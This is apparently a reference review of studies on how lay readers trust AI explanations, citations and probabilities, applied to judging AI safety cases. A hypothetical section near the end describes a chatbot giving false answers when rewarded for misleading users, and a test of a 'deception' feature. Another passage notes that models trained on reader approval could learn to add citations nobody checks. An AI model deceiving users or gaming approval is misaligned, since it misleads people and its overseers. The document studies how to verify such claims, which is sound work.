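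Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, and the robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three. One of them wrote that they had "deemed it to be intelligent" because they could not understand its output.

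The two groups valued the numbers for different reasons. Untrained participants saw them as a language too advanced for them, whereas students thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were roughly twice those of the untrained participants. On intelligence alone, the difference between the groups was not significant, so the safest conclusion is that training did not remove the effect. Participants could not rank robots as tied, so the results do not distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

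In Weisberg and colleagues' study of neuroscience explanations, experts resisted irrelevant detail but students did not. A few courses may teach people to respect a kind of evidence before they learn when it is worthless. An official who sends a report full of raw measurements to a junior colleague with a computing degree may therefore get little protection against irrelevant detail.

### Following the verdict

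Many AI products give a verdict first and an explanation second. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the explanation adds. The researchers asked 300 Americans to test what they described as an AI assistant that checks health information. Each person rated ten statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), saw the assistant's verdict and rated the statement again. The researchers had made half of the verdicts wrong.

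About a third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another group also saw bad reasons, which were vague, supported the opposite conclusion or were irrelevant to the claim (some mentioned cats when the claim was about people). The rest saw plausible reasons, which ChatGPT had written to support whichever answer the researchers requested. The table gives the share of people who moved towards the verdict, averaged here from the paper's figures for each statement.

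| | Verdict only | Bad reasons | Plausible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five wrong verdicts | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| Five right verdicts | 60% | 61% | 66% |

The verdict alone persuaded more than half of the people, and adding bad reasons made almost no difference. Readers did notice the bad reasons, since 42% of those who got them complained about the quality of the advice. Plausible reasons persuaded more people, and the gain was larger for wrong verdicts (17 points) than for right ones (6 points). That comparison is rough, because the statements differed and people who already agreed with a correct verdict could not be persuaded much further. Still, plausible reasons did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

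The assistant was wrong about five statements, and most people were initially right about three of them. Most were still right about all three after seeing the assistant's verdict without reasons. Adding bad reasons overturned the correct majority on one of the three statements, and adding plausible reasons overturned it on all three.

The experiment probably overstates how easily the AI persuades people. No participants rated the statements twice without hearing from the AI, so some may have changed their ratings just because they reconsidered, and nobody lost anything by being wrong. Its most useful finding may be that people's stated trust in the assistant was only weakly related to how much they changed their ratings, and even more weakly when the reasons were plausible. As Sergeeva and colleagues point out, you can distrust a system and still think it made a good point. So even if people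 say in a survey that they distrust AI companies, a well-written safety case from one of those companies might still persuade them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people answers from a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, to hard exam problems in subjects such as physics. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer, much like a well-educated official reading a safety case. They were again more likely to trust wrong answers when they saw an explanation than when they saw none, whether it was the model's own reasoning or written afterwards. The model's reasoning helped them confirm right answers but not catch wrong ones.

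Other tests of language models have found that explanations help, or that they matter little. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations made no significant difference to how much people trusted a planning system, and whether the plans were correct seemed to matter more. *LLM4Trust* (2026) had 20 volunteers judge how much one member of an online network trusted another, and found that reading a model's reasoning improved both their accuracy and their confidence. The researchers hid the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but hiding the answer removes what influenced most of Sergeeva and colleagues' participants. An official could easily try this by reading the evidence in a safety case before the top claim.

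### A lower grade than expected

Unlike the readers discussed so far, the people studied in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) had a personal stake in the system's output. They were taking an online course where learners graded one another's essays and needed the grades to earn a certificate. An algorithm adjusted the grades to account for harsh or careless graders.

The idea came from a university class in which some students had a stricter marker than others. Students were upset about this but calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction. When he showed them the original and corrected grades, they were upset again.

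In the experiment, 103 learners received their grade with one of three amounts of information. Some read a single sentence saying that the grade came from their peers. Others read that the course had adjusted it for their peers' bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The rest read this too, and saw the grade each peer had given and how the algorithm had changed it. All of them had graded their own essay beforehand, and Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the learner's own. The table shows average trust in the grading, from 0 to 6.

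| Information | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and method | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, method and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading much less than other learners did when they saw only the grade. This gap disappeared when learners also saw an explanation of the grading method, but returned when they were shown the individual grades as well. Among learners who got the grade they expected, the amount of information had no reliable effect on trust. Kizilcec argues that people look closely at an explanation when a result surprises them, and otherwise rely on general impressions.

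He offers two possible reasons why the extra detail undid the gain. It may have confused people, since they rated their understanding lower with the individual grades than with the method alone. Or it may have turned their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the grade they disliked. The first reason is hard to separate from the result because the trust score was the average of four questions, one of which asked how well people understood the grading, so a drop in reported understanding automatically lowered the score.

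Classmates' grades for the same essay can disagree widely. A learner who saw this had learned something true about the procedure, so her lower trust might have been justified. The middle explanation raised trust with a promise of fairness and a technical phrase that few learners could have assessed. The experiment didn't test whether the grades were accurate, so it can't show which group had the right amount of trust. It was also small, with 103 people spread over six cells, and the crucial drop in trust appeared only among the disappointed learners.

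### Explanations that hardly mattered

A symptom checker is an app that asks about a person's symptoms and suggests what may be wrong. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 healthy people in Britain a three-minute video of a symptom checker. The video ended with a diagnosis of either migraine, which most people know, or temporal arteritis, a rare and more serious disease that also causes head pain.

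The app then gave one of three short explanations or none. The explanations listed the symptoms that had counted most, reported that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis, or identified a different symptom that would have changed the diagnosis. For migraine, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust (p = .65). For temporal arteritis, the difference was larger but not significant (p = .09). Woodcock and colleagues call it marginal and suggest that explanations matter more when people don't know the disease. That is plausible, but separate tests found no significant differences for either disease in people's faith in the explanation or in how well they felt they understood it.

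The disease made a difference within some types of explanation. For example, when the app named the key symptoms, people tended to trust the diagnosis of temporal arteritis more than that of migraine, perhaps because a painful jaw and scalp are more distinctive than nausea. But when the app explained nothing, people felt they understood the migraine diagnosis better than the temporal arteritis one, so their knowledge of migraine probably accounts for some of these differences.

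One sentence at the end of a three-minute conversation may be too little to notice. The participants' comments suggest another problem. Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 worried that the app had missed something more serious. None of the explanations addressed that worry, because each was about the disease the app had chosen. (Two of the four researchers had worked for Babylon Health, a company with a symptom checker, and held share options in it, but the company had no part in the study.) Similarly, a safety case that explains at length why one attack would fail could leave the public just as uneasy about the attacks it does not mention.

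### What decides the direction

More information raised trust in the bar exam experiment but lowered it in the grading experiment. The kind of detail probably explains this difference better than the amount. Correll and colleagues chose extra facts that made a bad model look thorough, and their participants had no result of their own to be unhappy about. Kizilcec's disappointed learners saw the raw grades behind a result they already doubted. Similarly, in *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people trusted a language model less when they used a tool that showed the evidence behind each claim in its answers than when they used an ordinary interface. Their reliance on the model did not change significantly, perhaps because they were short of time.

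The effects of expectations and outcomes are hard to separate in the grading experiment, because too few learners got a better grade than expected for Kizilcec to study them, so every surprise he studied was a disappointment. If disappointment makes people read closely, the timing of a report matters a great deal. An official who reads a safety case before release, when nothing has gone wrong, is like the learners who got the grade they expected, and may hardly notice how good the explanation is. People who read the same document after an accident would be looking for a reason to blame someone. A general account of the developer's testing procedure might reassure them, but the individual test results might make them angrier, even if the results were sound.

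Readers' prior knowledge and attitudes can also limit how much an explanation affects their trust. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, some participants ignored the explanations when they felt sure of their own knowledge, and trust did not always match the quality of the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which people with favourable attitudes to AI relied on it too much, and attitudes were a better predictor than demographic traits of who would detect errors. Sergeeva and colleagues likewise found that age, gender and education did not consistently predict who would follow the assistant's advice. Someone choosing readers to review a safety case might therefore learn more by asking about their attitudes to AI than about their education.

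## Explanations that a reader can check

Most people in these experiments could not check for themselves whether the system was right. People who cannot check an answer have to go by how thorough the explanation looks, who wrote it, or whether they like the result. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why explanations so rarely improve decisions, and that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer.

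### A path through a maze

Fok and Weld consider a person who receives a recommendation from an AI system, perhaps with an explanation, and decides whether to accept it. The explanation helps only if she accepts more of the right recommendations or rejects more of the wrong ones, so it must help her tell them apart. An account of how the system reached its answer seldom does this, because a system can reach a wrong answer for reasons that sound sensible or a right one for reasons that sound silly. She needs a way to confirm the answer itself. For many of the decisions in this research, such as those that depend on whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can confirm the answer at the time, so Fok and Weld expect little from any explanation of them.

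One high standard for success is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Suppose Avery correctly identifies the subject of a photograph 80% of the time, and a very poor system does so 10% of the time. If Avery can always tell when the system is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself with 80% accuracy, which makes her right in 10% + (80% × 90%) = 82% of cases. With a system that was right 90% of the time, she would be right in 98% of cases. If she knew only the two success rates, her best strategy would be to always use the answer from whichever of them was more accurate, so she would score 80% with the poor system and 90% with the good one.

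Fok and Weld use a maze as an example of a task that allows checking. The system outputs that a route to the exit exists and draws it. Finding a route may take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of influential words is much less useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it. The review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can agree that the highlighted words are positive and still not know whether the review is. She has to read the whole review to find out, and the system was supposed to save her that work.

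Highlighting can work when the highlighted text contains the answer. If a reader wants to know where Einstein was born, and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm, she has her answer.

A drawn path can show only that the maze has a way out. If the line crosses a wall, the system's route is wrong, but there may be another. Fok and Weld also suspect that a single path would stop helping if the question were which of three exits was nearest, because the reader would then need the shortest route to each. This problem is worse in safety cases. A developer could show that a model can break into a network by recording one break-in, but no recording could show that it can't, because an inability argument must cover every route an attacker might take and a reader can follow only the routes that somebody tried.

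As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not enable verification, and 21 of those 24 produced no complementary performance. The other three did, but people in those comparisons did equally well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. The explanation enabled verification in the remaining five comparisons, all of which produced complementary performance. Such a clean split calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations enabled verification when the studies' results were already published, and they say that verifiability is a matter of degree. The five successes also came from similar tasks, such as mazes, trivia and multiple-choice questions, so something else about those tasks could explain the results.

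One objection is that an explanation can improve decisions without enabling any check. If the system is much better than the person, anything that persuades her to follow it will make her right more often. Fok and Weld accept this but doubt that such a person provides real oversight. They also think that someone who is right 60% of the time can reasonably follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the system turns out to be wrong. That argument depends on a long track record, which a newly released model does not have.

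For single decisions, Fok and Weld think it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. A route that leads out of a maze is a good route however the system found it. (They allow that faithful explanations may help people who debug or audit a system.) But in an interpretability report, researchers claim to have discovered what happened inside the system. A lay reader therefore needs a way to check that claim, which a faithful description does not provide by itself.

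### What checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that test the argument directly by keeping the task the same and varying how hard the explanation is to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and follow the system when checking isn't worth it. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, an explanation that takes as much work to check as the task takes to do should change nobody's behaviour, which might be why so many earlier studies found no benefit.

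Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also got the route, either drawn on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

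The table gives the main comparisons as estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. A negative figure means people accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and the result is reasonably firm if the interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | Size of maze | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | 10 × 10 | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | 25 × 25 | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
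| Drawn route instead of no explanation | 50 × 50 | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Drawn route instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Drawn route instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

Compared with no explanation, the drawn route clearly helped only in the largest maze. In the smallest, people could easily find the exit without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium maze too, and suggest that this maze was not hard enough. They may be right, but almost any result can fit the theory if researchers judge which tasks are hard after seeing the results.

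The written directions are better evidence because the prediction about them held in both mazes where the researchers tested it. The directions described the same kind of route as the drawing, but people who read them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. A developer who prints every test result in a long appendix makes the results checkable in roughly the same sense as the directions were.

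The 50-cent bonus also had the predicted effect. In a final experiment, 76 people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes. People therefore seem to respond to effort and reward, at least at this level of reward.

In one version of the maze, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, in an experiment with no predictions made in advance. The software also needed the location of the error to colour the route. A developer who could mark the errors in its own safety case this way would presumably just correct them, though an outside reviewer might mark them instead.

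Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", did not state how accurate it was, and gave no feedback during the main task. This makes the effect of effort easier to see. But a real safety case has a company's name on it, and a clear explanation may change both how much effort checking takes and what the reader thinks of the company.

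### When an easier check goes unused

The cost-benefit account fits into one line. Checking pays when

cost of checking < perceived chance of an error × loss if the error gets through

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a safety case contains a serious error, and that missing it would do 100 units of harm. Checking is then worth up to 5 units of effort to her, so she won't check if it takes 12. A clearer explanation reduces the effort to 3 units, which makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also reassures her, so that she puts the chance of an error at 2%, checking is worth only 2 units of effort to her and she won't do it. If the real chance is still 5%, she saves 3 units of effort but takes on an expected loss of 5 units.

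If the effort of checking counts as 3, she will check only if she thinks the chance of an error is above 3%. A developer who wants readers to check therefore has to make checking easy without reassuring them too much, but developers have an interest in reassuring them.

The rule also assumes that a check finds every error. If this official would recognise only half of the serious errors, checking would gain her only 2.5 units even at a perceived chance of 5%, so it would still not be worth the effort with the clear explanation. Lay readers may be sensible to skip the technical parts of a document, because they doubt that they would notice a mistake.

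### Citations that few people open

Citations make an answer easier to check, and they also reassure readers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, and others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

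People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations increased trust more than random ones, but five citations increased it no more than one. Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, and 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. These checks may have been slight, because the researchers counted them by tracking the mouse, and hovering over a citation was enough to display its web address.

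Participants trusted answers less when they had checked them. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they treat trust as a willingness not to monitor. But participants chose when to check, so the result doesn't show that checking lowered trust. Those who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Others may have lost trust when they found a link to something unrelated.

The researchers produced the relevant citations by putting each finished answer into a search engine and attaching the top results, so a reader who took the citations for the chatbot's sources was mistaken. But the study compared levels of trust, not the accuracy of the answers, so the extra trust could have been deserved.

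Under the rule above, a citation probably makes everyone who sees it think an error is less likely, but it reduces the effort of checking only for the few who would ever check. The results fit this interpretation, but the experiment did not measure either effect.

### Evidence beside the verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking much easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the verdict. Each of 208 participants judged eight verdicts, half of them wrong, with up to five minutes for each. Two boxes beside each verdict opened to show the documents behind it. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. This experiment is also the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two reports of it count as one piece of evidence.

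One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. A third group read only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score. The third row of the table gives the measure of calibrated acceptance introduced at the start of this reference.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
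| Wrong verdicts accepted | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Difference (points) | 36.6 | 39.3 | 37.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People who had an explanation opened less of the evidence, but the explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used the verdicts, right or wrong. This is a better result than in the studies where explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations helped people spot mistakes by pointing to particular parts of the documents, and some participants said they had found errors in the AI's logic that way.

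In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The cost-benefit account predicts such a difference, though people may also take more care when the task is fact-checking. Participants who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more (a correlation of −.29), and those who trusted it more tended to use the explanations (.26). Both correlations are small, but they fit the idea that doubt makes checking seem worthwhile.

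Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that it helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The participants also faced no consequences for asking for more research. An official who sends a safety case back for more tests delays a release and annoys the developer, so she may be less willing to do it.

The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants tried to judge the documents' reliability anyway, and some gave more credit to those that contained statistics. They could check whether the verdict matched the documents, but not whether the documents were true. Similarly, readers of a safety case can check that the claim matches the reported test results, but will usually have to trust the results themselves.

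### Two assessments from one system

More detail about an AI system's workings was less helpful in a study of used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 car advertisements each and asked whether the price was reasonable. An AI system provided an overall assessment, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants saw only that assessment. The others also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the technical specifications alone.

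People who saw the separate assessments followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Their calibrated acceptance score was 10.5 points, against 11.7 for the others. The extra detail made them more likely to follow the system whether it was right or wrong.

The change came from the advertisements where the two assessments agreed. For those, the share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the advertisements so that the system was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation anyway, even though both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake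 twice. The figures for wrong advice are based on only 16 advertisements, eight with agreement and eight without, so their exact size is uncertain.

Written reasons raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but this does not contradict Fok and Weld, because the participants improved by following the system more often. Accuracy was 61.8% in the group with the least information and 66.9% in the group with the most, while anyone who followed the system every time would have scored about 75%. If the system had been less accurate than its users, the same display would probably have lowered their accuracy.

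The car buyers could look at the photographs and specifications themselves, and the fact-checkers could read the documents. The fact-checkers may have separated right from wrong so much better because a document can directly contradict a claim, while a photograph of a clean car doesn't show what the car is worth. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

Interpretability researchers could easily create false confirmation. They might report that a measurement inside the model and the model's own account of its reasoning point to the same cause. A lay reader will probably find this agreement convincing. She should ask whether one mistake could have produced both results, for instance if the researchers used the model's account to decide what to measure.

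### Quotations and debates

Another way to help someone who cannot read all the material is to have two sides argue for opposite answers. The earlier results that Fok and Weld collected are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could ask an AI questions did better than either people or the AI alone. A reader who can ask questions can request a missing step, but Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations take more time and can reinforce people's biases.

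The judge of a debate could check that quotations from the source are genuine more easily than find out what they leave out. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Warren and colleagues include evidence that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A judge who checked only the wording might accept part of a real quotation like this one. Debate is attractive because the other side has a reason to point out what is missing.

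Developers might also train models to write explanations that people can check. If they rewarded explanations that readers approved of, the model could learn to add citations that nobody opens. To avoid this, they would need to mix in wrong answers and reward the model only when readers accepted right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Who has done the checking

The reader may therefore be able to check the material in a safety case or interpretability report herself, a third party she has reason to trust may already have checked it, or it may only look checkable. The same document often contains all three kinds. The table uses the cyber case from the start of this reference, with invented details.

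| What the document contains | Who can check it | What the check would establish |
|---|---|---|
| A readable record of one attempt, in which the model gets in but never reaches the right machine | The reader | That this attempt failed |
| A signed statement that outside testers repeated the attempts | The testers, who had access to the model | That the result did not depend on the developer's own staff |
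| A reference to an internal report that the developer will not release | Nobody outside the company | Nothing, for this reader |

Readers can check only a small part of such a document, but not every reader needs to be able to check it. Fok and Weld describe research on groups solving problems such as mathematical puzzles. One member with the right answer was enough, provided that she could demonstrate it and the others knew enough to recognise it as right. Similarly, if the expert gives jurors a demonstration, one juror who can follow it may be able to convince the others.

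The main reason to use a third-party auditor is to save effort. If a check takes 12 units of effort and a hundred readers each do it, they use 1,200 in total. An auditor could put 200 into a much better check and publish the result. Readers would then have to judge whether the auditor was competent and independent, which is a more familiar kind of question than whether a feature means what its label implies, though how well officials can answer it is a separate matter.

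Including material that only looks checkable does more harm than omitting it. A random citation, or a second assessment from the same model, makes the reader think an error is less likely without giving her a way to find one. Such material can be hard to recognise, because a random citation looks the same as a genuine one until someone opens it. The reader can ask whether anyone independent has followed it up and what they found.

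Checks that few readers carry out can still be useful if the document is public. Even if only one reader in ten looks up a citation, someone will probably soon catch a false one in a system card with thousands of readers, and the developer knows this. The citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment lacked this protection because each participant saw answers to her own questions. The protection also requires that a reader who finds an error can tell the others, which a juror can do only in the jury room.

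### A feature called "deception"

Suppose researchers find a feature in a chatbot, label it "deception", and report that it was inactive while the chatbot answered questions about its own safety. They include a chart of the feature's activity and conclude that the answers were honest.

A lay reader can confirm that the line on the chart stays near zero, but she can't tell from this whether the chatbot deceives people. The feature may have nothing to do with deceiving people. As with the refusal circuit, its name may reflect only when it is active, for instance in passages about liars. The chatbot might also mislead users by means that don't involve this feature.

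Suppose the researchers make a prediction instead. They take 100 simple factual questions that the chatbot normally answers correctly. When its instructions offer a reward for misleading the user, it answers 80 of them falsely. The researchers predict that if they switch the feature off, the chatbot will give fewer than 20 false answers, and that if they switch off an unrelated feature, the number will stay near 80. They give the prediction to an auditor, who runs the test and publishes all the answers. A reader can compare the answers with the facts and count the false ones without knowing what a feature is.

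If the chatbot still gives about 80 false answers after the auditor switches off the feature called "deception", the reader can see that the prediction has failed. The feature may be irrelevant, or the model may have another way of producing the same answers. If the number falls whichever feature the auditor switches off, perhaps any interference disrupts the behaviour. If it falls only when the auditor switches off the "deception" feature, the reader has good evidence that this feature contributes to these false answers.

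She still doesn't know whether the name is right. The feature might have more to do with pursuing rewards or playing a part, and switching it off could reduce the false answers in either case. The result also doesn't show that the chatbot is honest whenever the feature is inactive, which was the original conclusion. That is a claim about everything the chatbot might do, so it has the same weakness as the claim that a maze has no way out. To test it, researchers would have to collect cases in which the chatbot misled somebody and report how often the feature was inactive. An official who reads that the "deception" feature was inactive could ask for that figure first.

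The reader can't see inside the model, so she also has to trust that the auditor switched off the right feature. But she can easily read a random sample of the published answers. If the report claims that fewer than 20 out of 100 answers are false and she finds eight false ones in a sample of ten, she can tell that something is wrong with the report without understanding how the model works.

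## How lay readers take probabilities, test results and stated confidence

Lay readers can sometimes check a claim themselves, for example by counting the false answers in a published sample, but more often they get a figure that someone else has worked out, such as the strength of a match, a failure rate or a degree of confidence. Most research on how laypeople interpret such figures comes from forensic science, where experts have long argued about how to present them to juries.

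### What a likelihood ratio does

Most experts in forensic statistics favour the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two rival hypotheses. Suppose an anonymous caller makes a threat and an expert compares the recording with a suspect's voice. She testifies that the similarities are 1,000 times more likely if the suspect made the call than if somebody else did, which is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Jurors can't work out from this ratio alone how likely the suspect is to be the caller, because that also depends on the rest of the evidence.

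Say the rest of the evidence leaves 101 people who could equally well have made the call. Before the expert speaks, the odds on this suspect are 1 to 100. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/100 × 1,000 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Counting people may make this easier to follow. Suppose there are 1,010 suspects in cases like this one, and 10 made the call while 1,000 did not. If the comparison matches every caller and one in 1,000 of the others, it matches 11 people, 10 of whom are callers.

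A juror who forgets the starting odds will read the ratio itself as the odds of guilt and put the probability of guilt at 99.9%. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. Here it leads the juror to think there is a 0.1% chance that the suspect is the wrong man, when the chance is 9%. If 100,000 other people could have made the call, the same ratio would leave the odds of guilt at 1 to 100, but the juror would still put the probability at 99.9%.

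Readers can easily make the same mistake with a measurement inside a model. Suppose a "deception" feature is active in 90% of a chatbot's deceptive answers and 0.9% of its honest ones, a ratio of 100. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones. The feature is active in 90 of the deceptive answers and about 900 of the honest ones, so an answer that activates it is deceptive only about 9% of the time. If the researchers report only the ratio, readers can't work this out, because they have no way of knowing what share of answers is deceptive.

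### What people do with the ratio

To see how much weight people give a ratio, researchers ask for their odds before and after the evidence and divide:

effective likelihood ratio = odds after ÷ odds before

If a juror's odds move from 1:100 to 1:10 after an expert presents a likelihood ratio, the juror's effective ratio is 10, whatever number the expert gave. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers, nine of which compared people's updating with Bayes' theorem. In eight of those nine, the average effective ratio was weaker than the ratio presented, usually much weaker. When the ratio presented was 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10.

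Some of that shortfall comes from how researchers measured it. Several studies asked for a probability from 0 to 100, and even a person who moves from 1% to 99% has an effective ratio of only 9,801. Others asked about guilt when the expert had testified only about the source of a trace, and a juror can accept that a fingerprint is the defendant's and still doubt that he committed the crime.

Most of the experiments also presented the ratio without the explanation an expert could give in court. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videoed testimony about whether a suspect was the speaker in a recording. The expert gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and the background to the case made the suspect seem more or less likely to be the speaker from the start. Some participants also heard the expert explain what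 the ratio meant and how to use it. The table gives the results as Morrison and colleagues report them (the two papers share three authors).

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' theorem requires | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave the ratio as their final odds | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Both rows exclude people who started from even odds and gave the ratio as their answer, because for them the correct answer and the fallacious one are the same number. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation had improved understanding.

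A better explanation might help more. This one used a ratio of 4 as its example, so participants had to apply the method to a different number. Its first worked example also started from even odds, which may have taught some of them the fallacy.

People who rated the testimony more highly gave the ratio more weight, which may be sensible. If a laboratory wrongly declares a match once in 100 comparisons, a reported match can't justify a ratio much above 100, even if only one person in a million shares the profile. An innocent suspect is far more likely to match through the laboratory's mistake than by coincidence. A juror who treats a ratio of 1 million as 10 may understand the number but assume, perhaps too harshly, that the expert wrongly reports a match about one time in ten.

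This would also explain why the type of evidence matters. According to Morrison and colleagues, *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) found that people gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoeprint. Interpretability findings don't have DNA's track record in court, so jurors will probably treat a large ratio from an interpretability researcher more like one from a shoeprint.

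### Strong evidence and very strong evidence

Discounting would do less harm if people still gave stronger evidence more weight, but they do so only roughly. Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, gave a nationally representative sample of jury-eligible American adults a robbery case in which an examiner either declared a fingerprint match outright or gave its strength as a number. Strong numerical evidence had about the same effect as the declaration. Weaker numerical evidence lowered people's ratings of how likely the defendant was to have left the prints, but people did not otherwise distinguish between the strengths.

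Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, describe the same study as finding no significant differences across ratios from 10 to 100,000. The two accounts differ about the weakest evidence, but on either one a thousandfold increase in strength could leave a juror's judgement unchanged. (Rogers and Vanderplas were themselves studying a program that scores bullet matches from 0 to 1, and such a score is not a likelihood ratio.)

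Morrison and colleagues suggest that people sort ratios into two groups, weak and strong, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment they review, by Ribeiro and colleagues, ratios of 5 and 55 produced about the same average judgement, and ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 all produced about the same higher one. The two-group idea is a conjecture from a handful of studies, most of which tested only two values. If it is right, an expert who overstates a ratio of 50 as 500 would sway a jury much more than one who overstates 1,000 as 100,000, which would have no effect.

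### Percentages, counts and words

Small changes in wording can matter more than large changes in the number. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2001 study in which Koehler asked people how many members of a population of 500,000 would match a DNA profile. If one person in 1,000 matches, for instance, the answer is 500. Of those given the proportion as a frequency, 60.7% answered correctly, compared with 42.1% of those given it as a probability. Even with frequencies, about two in five people got this one-step calculation wrong.

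The format also affected what people believed about the suspect. Newswise's *Conviction or acquittal* describes experiments by Koehler in which some mock jurors heard that the suspect had, for example, a 0.1% chance of matching by coincidence, while others heard that one person in 1,000 would match. Times Higher Education, in what appears to be an account of the same work, reports that 56% of the first group thought the suspect 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second. The second wording also makes people think of others who would match, so the switch from percentages to frequencies may not be the whole cause.

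A developer can state the same rate as "a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer" or "1,000 harmful answers in every million." The percentage encourages a user to think about her own next question, while the count encourages her to think about everyone's. An official deciding for the whole public therefore needs the count.

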